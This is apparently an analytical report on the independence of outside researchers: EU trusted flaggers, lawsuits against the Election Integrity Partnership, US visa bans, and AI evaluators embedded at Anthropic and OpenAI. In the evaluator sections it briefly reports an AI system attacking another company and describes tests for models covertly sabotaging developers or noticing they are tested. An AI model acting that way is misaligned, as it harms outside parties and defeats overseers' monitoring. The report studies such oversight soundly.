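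Defenders of the law reply that a flagger cannot remove anything. The platform reviews a flagger's reports first, but it decides whether the post is illegal. Users can challenge a removal, and a regulator can suspend a flagger that sends too many inaccurate reports. *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, by the House Judiciary Committee's Democratic minority, compares the duty to remove illegal content with American laws on child abuse images and copyright. American and European scholars also wrote to the committee that the DSA strengthens free expression by giving users procedural rights.

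The reply works well against the claim that flaggers issue orders for the state, but less well against the worry about selective reporting, because neither the platform nor the user can see which illegal posts a flagger chose to ignore. Users can also appeal only after the platform has removed a post, and many will not bother.

Researchers could test some of this. Flaggers must give a yearly account that breaks down their reports by platform and type of content, and states what the platform did. Researchers could compare how often platforms rejected reports, or later restored the posts, for flaggers that take state money and those that do not. To detect political selection, they would also need to check which posts the flagger reported from a sample of similar posts by the government's supporters and opponents.

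The critics' argument applies poorly to AI Forensics, because its core funding comes from private foundations and, in its Grok study, it counted images rather than requesting the removal of particular posts. Its paid work for regulators raises a milder version of the critics' concern. AI Forensics could partly address this by naming the authority that commissioned each study, as it already names its donors.

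## Lawsuits, subpoenas and visa bans against outside researchers

Plaintiffs in American courts accused researchers of censoring speech on a government's behalf before anyone accused Europe's trusted flaggers of the same thing. The main target was the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false rumours about the 2020 presidential election. A lawsuit forced the researchers to hand over internal records, so outsiders now know an unusual amount about how the group worked.

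### From rumour to ticket

Alex Stamos, then director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, started the Election Integrity Partnership in the summer of 2020. The other members were a University of Washington research centre, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and Graphika, a company that analyses social media. They looked for rumours that might keep people from voting, confuse them about how to vote or discredit the result without evidence. The observatory also studied generative AI, and in 2023 it found images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset used to train image generators.

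Renée DiResta, who helped to lead the partnership, describes its procedure in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026). She writes as a defendant in the lawsuit, but the rulings she quotes support the outline:

1. An analyst, usually a student, spotted a rumour, or an outsider sent a tip. The partnership had invited both the Democratic and the Republican national committees to send tips.
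2. The analyst opened a ticket, a case file in ordinary project-management software, and noted whether the rumour fell within the project's scope.
3. If a post seemed to be a significant breach of a platform's own election rules, the partnership sometimes shared the ticket with that platform.
4. The platform decided what to do.

According to Stanford University's *Stanford files amicus brief in Murthy v. Missouri*, the partnership flagged 4,784 web addresses. Platforms acted on 35% of those it reported to them, usually by adding a label that pointed to authoritative information. After the election, the researchers counted every tweet that mentioned one of the ten most viral rumours. The total was 22 million, which critics often claim is the number of tweets the partnership censored.

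The partnership was also in contact with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Department of Homeland Security agency that helps protect elections. Stanford describes the relationship as arm's-length and says that CISA had no part in creating the partnership and that the project received no federal money for its election research. The observatory won a federal grant in 2021 to study disinformation, but the money arrived in 2022. The dispute is therefore mainly about the partnership's contact with the government rather than federal funding.

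### Censorship by proxy?

The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee argued that the partnership let officials indirectly suppress lawful speech, which the First Amendment forbids them to do directly. The amendment does not stop a private platform from deleting a post or a private researcher from asking it to. If officials can encourage researchers to set up a reporting channel, and platforms know that those researchers talk to officials, the government may get posts removed without making a demand that someone could challenge in court.

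The committee's best evidence was a July 2020 email in which an Atlantic Council director told colleagues that they had set up the partnership at the request of Homeland Security and CISA. Stanford denies there was such a request. The email is awkward for the researchers, but it doesn't show that officials chose which posts to report.

Stanford replied that discussing its research with officials does not make a university part of the government. It said a report sent to a platform is like a letter to the editor, which the writer has a right to send and the editor is free to ignore. The researchers also said they had flagged posts from across the political spectrum.

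The comparison with a letter is fair about the platforms' freedom, since they took no action on most of the reports. It is less convincing about pressure, because an editor might read a letter differently if its author were also talking to a government department that the editor wanted to keep happy. The figures cannot settle this, because a platform that ignored two-thirds of the reports might still have acted on some of the others for fear of the government. A critic would need evidence about particular posts to show that, and the plaintiffs later had a chance to look for it.

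### What the courts decided

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the states of Missouri and Louisiana and several social media users sued federal officials over pressure on platforms. Two of those users, Jill Hines, who campaigned against COVID-19 restrictions, and Jim Hoft, founder of the right-wing website The Gateway Pundit, also sued the researchers themselves in *Hines v. Stamos*. America First Legal, a group founded by Stephen Miller, now a senior White House adviser, represented them and accused the researchers of conspiring with the government to run a mass-surveillance and censorship programme.

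| Ruling | What the court decided | What it did not decide |
|---|---|---|
| *Murthy*, district court, July 2023 | Temporarily barred much of the federal government from many contacts with platforms, and from working with Stanford's projects | The final outcome of the case |
| *Murthy*, appeals court, September 2023 | Narrowed the order and removed the part about Stanford | The final outcome of the case |
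| *Murthy*, Supreme Court, June 2024 | The plaintiffs had no standing to seek the order | Whether officials had violated the First Amendment |
| *Hines*, district court, July 2026 | The plaintiffs had no standing, and the court had no jurisdiction | Whether the partnership's contacts with officials were proper in general |
| *Hines*, appeals court, November 2026 | Hines had not traced her injury to Stanford or Stamos | The same question |

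Standing is the right to bring a case. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the court can trace to the defendant and could remedy.

Judge Terry Doughty, who issued the 2023 order, wrote that if the allegations were true, the case involved the most massive attack on free speech in American history. DiResta denies saying that the partnership was designed to "get around" doubts about the government's legal authority, a statement she says Doughty attributed to her four times. She felt unable to correct him in public because her own case was before him. Techdirt's *5th Circuit Cleans Up District Court's Silly Jawboning Ruling* (2023) reported that the Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, narrowed the order in September 2023.

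The Supreme Court then reversed what remained of the order, 6–3. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts, so the majority wanted evidence linking a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's action against a particular plaintiff. The dissenters thought that Hines, at least, had shown enough. *Plaintiffs Lack Standing to Sue Over Government Jawboning* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, noted that the decision ended the order for the time being but not the case, which went back to the lower court.

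In *Hines*, the court went further into the facts about the researchers. In December 2024 Doughty allowed discovery on jurisdiction, which required each side to hand over relevant documents. America First Legal declared victory and predicted that the records would prove censorship. On 1 July 2026 Doughty dismissed the case, agreeing with the defendants that discovery had confirmed there was no factual basis to conclude that they had coerced any platform into censoring the plaintiffs.

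Hines's material appeared in a single ticket. According to *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026), the Fifth Circuit recounted that the Democratic National Committee sent the partnership more than 200 web pages and posts on 8 September 2020. In one of the posts, Hines urged followers to lobby for an end to the COVID-19 public-health emergency. Her lawyers stressed that Facebook took action against her page within a day. But the analyst had marked the material as out of scope, discovery revealed no message to Facebook about her, and Facebook took no action on that post.

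Hoft had slightly more evidence for his claim. Nineteen tickets contained Gateway Pundit material, and the partnership sent some of them to platforms. In one case, Facebook had labelled the post hours before the report arrived. Twitter suspended Hoft in February 2021, after the election project had ended, and discovery produced no evidence connecting the researchers to the suspension.

Hoft did not appeal, but Hines did, and her lawyers argued that proof might exist in Slack or Zoom messages they had never requested. The appeals court rejected this argument on 24 November 2026. Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026) also covers the ruling. Republican presidents had appointed all three judges. The ruling does not set a precedent, and because the dismissal was without prejudice, it does not in itself prevent a new suit.

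DiResta goes too far in concluding that the censorship theory has lost in every court that examined the evidence. Two courts accepted parts of the related case against the government in 2023, before the Supreme Court reversed them. The *Hines* rulings undermine the specific claim that the partnership had these two plaintiffs censored. Stanford also overstated its case when it said that the partnership never called for censorship. The appeals court found that participants sometimes recommended actions to platforms, and people who regard labels or removals as censorship will object to those recommendations.

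None of the courts had to decide whether the partnership was right about the rumours.

### The cost of winning

The lawsuit against the researchers lasted more than three years, and for much of that time a House subcommittee led by Republican Jim Jordan was also demanding documents. The researchers won in court, but by then the Stanford Internet Observatory had wound down. Stanford spent millions on the legal fight, according to Renée DiResta, who says she lost her job because of the attacks.

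In 2024 Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory because of outside pressure, and said that the founding grants were running out. A judge in a later case, relying on a newspaper report rather than making his own finding, wrote that the observatory lost its funding and leaders because of pressure from the inquiry, document demands and litigation. Both accounts may be partly right, because a group whose grants are about to expire is more vulnerable to outside pressure, and donors may hesitate to renew grants if their money could go towards paying lawyers.

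DiResta believes that America First Legal sued to drain the researchers' resources. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) similarly describes the suit as having succeeded at actual censorship before it failed in court. The plaintiffs' motives are hard to prove, and their lawyers say they were defending free speech. But defending the suit would have cost the same even if the plaintiffs had sincerely believed every allegation. A small non-profit without a wealthy university behind it might have had to settle or close long before discovery could help it.

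### Visa bans

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreign officials responsible for censoring Americans. The internal memo behind the announcement was broader, covering any foreign national "responsible for, or complicit in" such censorship, along with immediate family members. But its examples mostly involved state power, such as threatening to arrest people for posts on American platforms or fining platforms that did not remove content.

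*Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) traces how the visa policy grew. In July 2025 the State Department used it against a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, several colleagues and members of their families. In early December a cable reportedly told consular officers to search the work histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire foreign staff. The cable listed fact-checking, content moderation, compliance and work against misinformation as signs of possible complicity in censorship.

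On 5 December the European Commission fined X, and Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 23 December he barred five Europeans from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Elon Musk in a letter about penalties under EU law
- Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had produced
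- Clare Melford, whose Global Disinformation Index rated news sites by their risk of spreading disinformation
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse to get posts removed

Ahmed was already a permanent resident of the United States. Rubio had declared him deportable four days earlier without warning him. On 25 December, a court in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

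The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has about 500 members in 47 countries, including Ahmed's and Melford's organisations. It sued in March 2026, arguing that the policy punished people for their opinions and frightened its members into silence.

#### What researchers stopped doing

The coalition has unusually direct evidence of self-censorship among its members. Some who were not US citizens removed their names from its website or declined to be named in its report on the state of independent technology research. The coalition could not find members willing to speak publicly about their work, and some members narrowed their research. Many stopped signing in at the events that still took place, and they would not share what they knew with anyone who was not there.

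One anonymous member of the coalition skipped its 2025 summit in Berlin for fear of being refused re-entry to the United States, and now works for the coalition only behind the scenes. Emma Briant, a British academic at Notre Dame, said in a sworn statement that she censors herself in writing and in public talks, and that she considers the risk of detention even when invited to events within the United States. The coalition suspended its American events. It also split its annual summit in two, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars, so that nobody would have to cross a border.

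These statements came from people who wanted the court to stop the policy, and there is no figure for how many of the 500 members changed their behaviour. They are still more credible than general complaints about a chilling effect because they describe specific decisions, some of which lost the coalition money or contributors. Few describe a researcher altering a result. As with the Ethiopian groups that lost their foreign funding, the main loss was probably work that nobody did or published. CCDH, however, kept working and released its Grok estimate about a month after Rubio acted against its director.

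#### The July 2026 order

The government replied that the members' fears were subjective and that they had withdrawn voluntarily. In a filing reported in Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio et al* (2026), it said the policy was aimed at foreigners who help foreign governments censor Americans. At the hearing, its lawyer said that someone who merely argued for content moderation and had no link to a foreign government had nothing to fear.

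Judge James Boasberg thought this limit would matter a great deal if officials observed it. But the government had not connected Ahmed, Melford or the two HateAid leaders to any use of foreign state power. When he asked about the five cases, the government's lawyer said it would be unfair to judge the policy's scope by them. Boasberg did not accept this, because the State Department had announced those cases itself and said it was ready to add more names.

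The judge concluded on 14 July 2026 that the policy probably violated the First Amendment, because it burdened people who wanted platforms to moderate more, while foreigners who wanted less moderation had no comparable reason to worry. He therefore suspended the policy while the case continues, and the suspension is not limited to the coalition's members.

Boasberg accepted that the government may respond to foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States, and he called Breton's case a closer one. He did not decide whether any particular person could enter or stay in the country, or whether the policy was too vague or amounted to illegal coercion. He also declined to issue the broad order against retaliation that the coalition had requested, so members who testified have less protection than they wanted.

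The two sides then argued about how much of the policy he had suspended. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a case page from the coalition's own lawyers, lists a 4 November order that extended the suspension to another disputed paragraph. The page lists no appeal. The case is still open, and researchers deciding whether to settle in the United States have to consider that the policy could return.

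### When companies go to court

Companies can impose similar burdens on their own. X sued CCDH in 2023 after the group reported that the platform was failing to remove hate speech. X said CCDH had collected posts in breach of the platform's terms, used another organisation's login to reach restricted data, and driven away advertisers with misleading research. X did not sue for defamation, which would have put the accuracy of the reports at issue. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that the suit was about punishing CCDH for its speech. X appealed.

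In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several non-profits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional company, including the advocacy group Encode and The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, and said it wanted to know whether he was funding or coordinating its critics. It had some reason to ask Encode, which had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Encode said that it took no money from Musk and that OpenAI had also asked for its messages about a California AI safety bill, which had much less to do with the lawsuit.

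Lawyers in an American civil case can usually subpoena an organization's files without first getting a judge's approval. The organization must then search its files or pay a lawyer to object, even if it has done nothing wrong and is not a party to the case.

### Findings and targets

Nothing in the *Hines* rulings suggests that closeness to government changed what the Election Integrity Partnership found, but this is limited reassurance because the courts were examining whether two plaintiffs had been harmed, not whether the research was biased. As with trusted flaggers, testing for bias would require comparing how the analysts treated similar rumours that helped each party. Contact with government could also have influenced which subjects they studied. False claims about voting procedures were a natural priority for an agency that protects elections, though a research group might well have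 chosen them anyway.

Contact with officials had a much clearer effect on the group's legal vulnerability. The First Amendment restrains the government, so the plaintiffs needed a link to officials to turn a complaint about private researchers into a constitutional case. Meetings with CISA and one careless email provided enough of a link for the case to reach discovery, and the claim would have been much weaker without them.

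Keeping a distance from the American government would not have protected every group, however. X sued CCDH over how it obtained data, and OpenAI asked its critics about their donors. The United States barred HateAid's leaders from entry over work aimed mostly at helping people in Germany. Opponents can investigate anything a watchdog depends on, and a group that avoids officials still needs data and money.

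The partnership's records helped both sides. Jordan obtained and published its tickets, and America First Legal used discovery to look for proof of censorship. But the tickets also showed that an analyst had looked at the Democrats' list, found nothing about the election in Hines's post and not pursued it. If the partnership had kept no log, or had deleted it when the subpoenas began, it would have had only its own word to counter what the timing of Facebook's action suggested.

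## AI evaluators between government contracts and company access

The Election Integrity Partnership took no federal money for its election research, but its contacts with officials still kept it in court for three years. Some AI evaluators have much closer ties to governments, which pay them to build tests and advise on risks. These evaluators often also need access from AI companies, and since October 2026 a few have had staff working inside those companies.

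### What governments buy

The EU's AI Office buys outside help to assess the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots. Five lots each cover a type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, loss of control over AI systems, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. The sixth pays for software to test AI agents. The newsletter also reports that Kai Zenner, an adviser at the European Parliament, warned that EU member states were short of money and losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies.

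FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks and works on AI governance. The consortium also has three subcontractors, including the research centre GovAI. According to FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the work will take three years. The group will hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk scenarios and thresholds. It will also develop tests, probe how far models could help an attacker, and brief the Commission on new developments.

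This gives the consortium influence over both the standard and the test. If it proposes a low threshold for danger, more models will cross it, and the AI Office may need more of the consortium's testing. A high threshold would suit the companies. Officials take part in the workshops and can object, but they presumably hired the consortium because they lacked some of its expertise.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a contract with Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, to study and test how well advanced models can hack and act on their own. Eighteen organisations bid. DSIT had estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million but signed for £5 million, and the notice gives no reason for the increase. A second DSIT notice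 (2025) lists a contract with Smarter Society, a small London company, to run a fund that bought tests of dangerous capabilities from outsiders. That contract ended in March 2025, but the notice is dated October 2025.

| Contract | Contractor | Value | Duration | Published terms on confidentiality and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, CBRN risks | FAR.AI's consortium | Part of the €9.08 million | Three years | None in the announcement |
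| UK, cyber and autonomous capabilities | Rethink Priorities UK | £5 million | From July 2025, with no end date in the notice | None in the notice |
| UK, evaluation fund | Smarter Society | £2.3 million | October 2024 to March 2025 | None in the notice |

The full contracts probably cover confidentiality and publication, but outsiders cannot tell from the notices whether a contractor may publish a finding that embarrasses the department, or how long it would have to wait.

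### Contractors who criticise companies

Some of the AI Office's contractors also criticise AI companies in public. SaferAI was already part of the CBRN consortium when its director, Henry Papadatos, told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that recent steps by AI companies were good but depended on the companies' goodwill, which he did not think was enough. He and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, also signed a public letter that month asking companies to give evaluators much more access.

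This is weak evidence of independence from the AI Office, since a regulator has little reason to mind its contractors criticising the companies it regulates. A better test would be whether SaferAI or FAR.AI publicly criticised the office itself, such as for enforcing the law too timidly. Criticism of the companies could also cause trouble in an enforcement case, where a company's lawyers could quote Papadatos to argue that the people who tested its model had already made up their minds. Cambodian officials similarly distrusted a forest monitor that also campaigned.

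SecureBio helps the AI Office assess advanced models and also works as an evaluator for Anthropic, which develops one of them. If SecureBio gave the AI Office a harsh finding about Anthropic's model, it could lose its access at Anthropic. It might also learn something at Anthropic that it has promised not to pass on. Separate teams would reduce the confidentiality problem but not the risk of losing access, because both teams would still depend on the same organisation's income and reputation.

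### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside testers usually examined a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while its developer is still using it internally. The danger also depends on the developer's monitors and procedures, which testers who see only the finished model cannot examine. Models may also recognise that they are being tested.

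NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo uses this incident as its main example and says it arose so early in development that no test of a final version could have caught it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking work as an embedded evaluator at the time, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.

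In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to give evaluators access. Anthropic announced the following month, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the results, as Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

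In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

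Readers therefore know roughly what the redacted evidence concerns, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

Redaction was much less of a problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's later access to Anthropic was deeper, and the later subject was probably more valuable to competitors. Either could explain the difference. If deeper access is the reason, evaluators who see more may be able to publish a smaller share of what they see.

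#### Has access made METR lenient?

METR's published record offers some evidence against the theory that evaluators go easy on a company to protect their access. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the people using it (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It also found several weak steps in the reasoning and some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

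METR was more critical in May, when it concluded that part of another Anthropic risk report, on AI's contribution to research and development, did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the survey's sample size, questions and framing made the results weak evidence about risk.

Anthropic gave METR more access five months later, so this criticism evidently did not end the relationship. But both reviews mostly criticized Anthropic's reasoning. Neither included a public warning that a model was too dangerous to use, which would be much more damaging to the company. Anthropic may also have chosen METR because it could tolerate METR's kind of criticism.

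### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that the company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post that compares the agreements.

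| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes | The first phase covers only that run |
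| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is not accepting payment for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing power and supplies devices and a workspace. METR has said it takes no funding from the leading AI companies.

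OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Both organisations can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI's rules also include disclosure periods, which can delay publication. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one oversight body should see material withheld from the public.

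Apollo's rule on employee interviews could greatly limit what it can publish. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had switched off a safety monitor for a week, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this formally or look for proof in the records it is allowed to see. If OpenAI refused and Apollo had no access to the relevant records, it could tell the public that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer said.

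Transluce's restriction on internal-only models is hard to reconcile with the reason for embedding evaluators. Transluce can test at least one such model, but the public will learn nothing about the results, even though Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise in internal use.

Outside researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to NPR, if Apollo is contacted by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

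The critics are right about the pledge, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But Mowshowitz fairly points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit anyone, and he considers the four assessors credible. He is less sure that Goodfire's role counts as outside assessment, because it looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That refusal may show that Goodfire values its independence, but future offers could still affect its judgement.

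### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

An evaluator also depends on what employees are willing to say. In October 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR. SecurityWeek, apparently covering the same case, quotes OpenAI as saying the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information."

An AI company has good reasons for such policies. A leak could help competitors or criminals, and an employee who decides alone what an evaluator may see could breach a customer's privacy. METR's agreements with companies would also mean little if staff could ignore them. But if a company alone decides which disclosures are authorised, it can use the same policy to keep an evaluator from learning about a safety problem. Whether the dismissals were fair therefore depends on what the researchers passed on, whether METR was already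 entitled to it, and whether the researchers had first tried an approved route.

Even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious. Someone worried about a safety test may not know exactly what they are allowed to tell an evaluator, and may say nothing to be safe. The evaluator would not know what it had missed. A written promise not to punish employees for answering an approved evaluator's questions would reduce this risk, and the company could still act against other leaks.

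### How governments use access they did not negotiate

The American government relies partly on access that companies grant voluntarily. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its four agreements as a way of keeping that pledge. Curi reports that the White House favours letting the industry find ways to police itself. One official said companies have the most expertise and need to agree among themselves on what they want.

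Officials and lawmakers can still use the results. In a progress report, METR (2025) says its work will directly inform companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risks. Apollo's chief executive has spoken in the US Senate about misaligned AI. NPR reported that after METR's November report on Anthropic, some people called for rules on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement.

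This arrangement costs the government little, but the company chooses the evaluator, negotiates the terms and decides what to redact. A public authority that wants the evidence behind METR's November conclusions cannot get it from the published report and would have to ask Anthropic or use whatever legal powers it has.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and doubts that it has enough staff or independence for the job. METR does lack a bank supervisor's authority, because it works at Anthropic by invitation. The comparison is stronger on information, because METR has already published conclusions that officials and the public would otherwise have had to take from Anthropic. A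 law that required audits could build on that experience.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations, publishes AEF-1, the evaluators' shared code. The code's lead author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce.

AEF-1 covers the evaluator's working conditions and conflicts of interest. The evaluator should at least be able to ask the system open-ended questions, and ideally examine its internals. It needs enough time and computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and it should control the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented. The company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and disclose conflicts relevant to the particular evaluation. A checklist lets readers compare these conditions with how the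 evaluation was carried out.

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out five broader conditions for work inside AI companies. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and staff of several evaluators. Two months later, Transluce accepted its pilot at OpenAI, so the pilot's terms give an early indication of how far AI companies will accept these conditions in negotiations.

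| The letter's condition | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | OpenAI has four assessors |
| Open methods and findings, with redactions only for critical interests | Transluce will publish its terms and methods, but nothing on internal-only models |
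| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Transluce takes no fee that OpenAI could withdraw, but the details of a fuller assessment in 2027 remain open |
| Access like that of highly privileged employees | Transluce sees selected models and tests, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |

Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity. His organisation then had to decide whether to accept restricted access, much as election monitors must decide whether to work under poor conditions set by a government. Transluce accepted, published the restrictions before starting work, and promised to report which requests for access OpenAI refused. This is more honest than presenting the pilot as full access, but OpenAI can still benefit from a respected evaluator's involvement.

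The letter protects evaluators from retaliation and asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but it does not ask for the same protection for those staff.

### Job moves, donors and the next invitation

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the evaluators' own standard is too weak to show that they are independent. His first essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks readers to imagine the same network linking oil companies to an organisation that assesses their pollution.

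In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator with conflicts of interest that, he says, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch. Its founder left an AI company and gave his shares to his sister, who still works there. He started the evaluator with money from their father's charity, and the father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers the founder a lucrative job, and he worries that a harsh report would cost him both the job and future access.

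His real examples are less extreme, and the evaluators' disclosures support some of them better than others.

Bak-Coleman's best example concerns METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. The question is clearly too narrow, and Bak-Coleman has found a real gap in the standard. However, METR disclosed the talks even though the checklist did not require it to, and Bak-Coleman learned of them from the disclosure section of METR's own assessment.

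In another case, a former OpenAI consultant later helped write a Transluce report evaluating an OpenAI model. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* requires staff to report potential conflicts and lets the organisation remove people from an evaluation or supervise them more closely. Removal is mandatory only if someone works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant. Transluce therefore decides whether past consulting matters. Bak-Coleman also notes that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's spring report about OpenAI and three other companies, and that the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.

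Bak-Coleman's argument about Goodfire is weaker. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The investment could make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI, and the work for OpenAI could make it too lenient, but there is no finding yet to check for either bias.

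#### Money from employees

Bak-Coleman objects that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce discloses some of its donors' ties to these companies. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations, and nothing from the companies themselves. Transluce might evaluate both companies, and many AI employees hold shares in their employer, so a damaging report could affect a donor's wealth.

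The 38% figure could understate Transluce's financial ties to AI developers. Transluce counts someone as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they donated. That excludes former employees who still own shares, outside investors, and foundations set up by either. Transluce may have no such donors, but the figure doesn't rule them out.

The direction of any bias also depends on which company Transluce is evaluating. Transluce has much more money from Anthropic's staff than from OpenAI's, so it might be tempted to go easy on Anthropic or to be hard on OpenAI. Readers of the OpenAI pilot who worry about this money should therefore check adverse findings most closely. The policy helps by requiring Transluce to disclose, alongside its findings, funding from the evaluated developer, its immediate competitors and their employees.

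#### The evaluators' replies

Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees are well suited to evaluate a company's models. They are probably right, and evaluators might have too few people to do the work if they excluded everyone who had worked in the industry or had a friend there.

This is a good reason not to exclude people, but not for omitting their past jobs from a disclosure. Bak-Coleman points out that the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. AEF-1 could add a similar question about recent jobs, consulting and pending offers without removing anyone from an evaluation.

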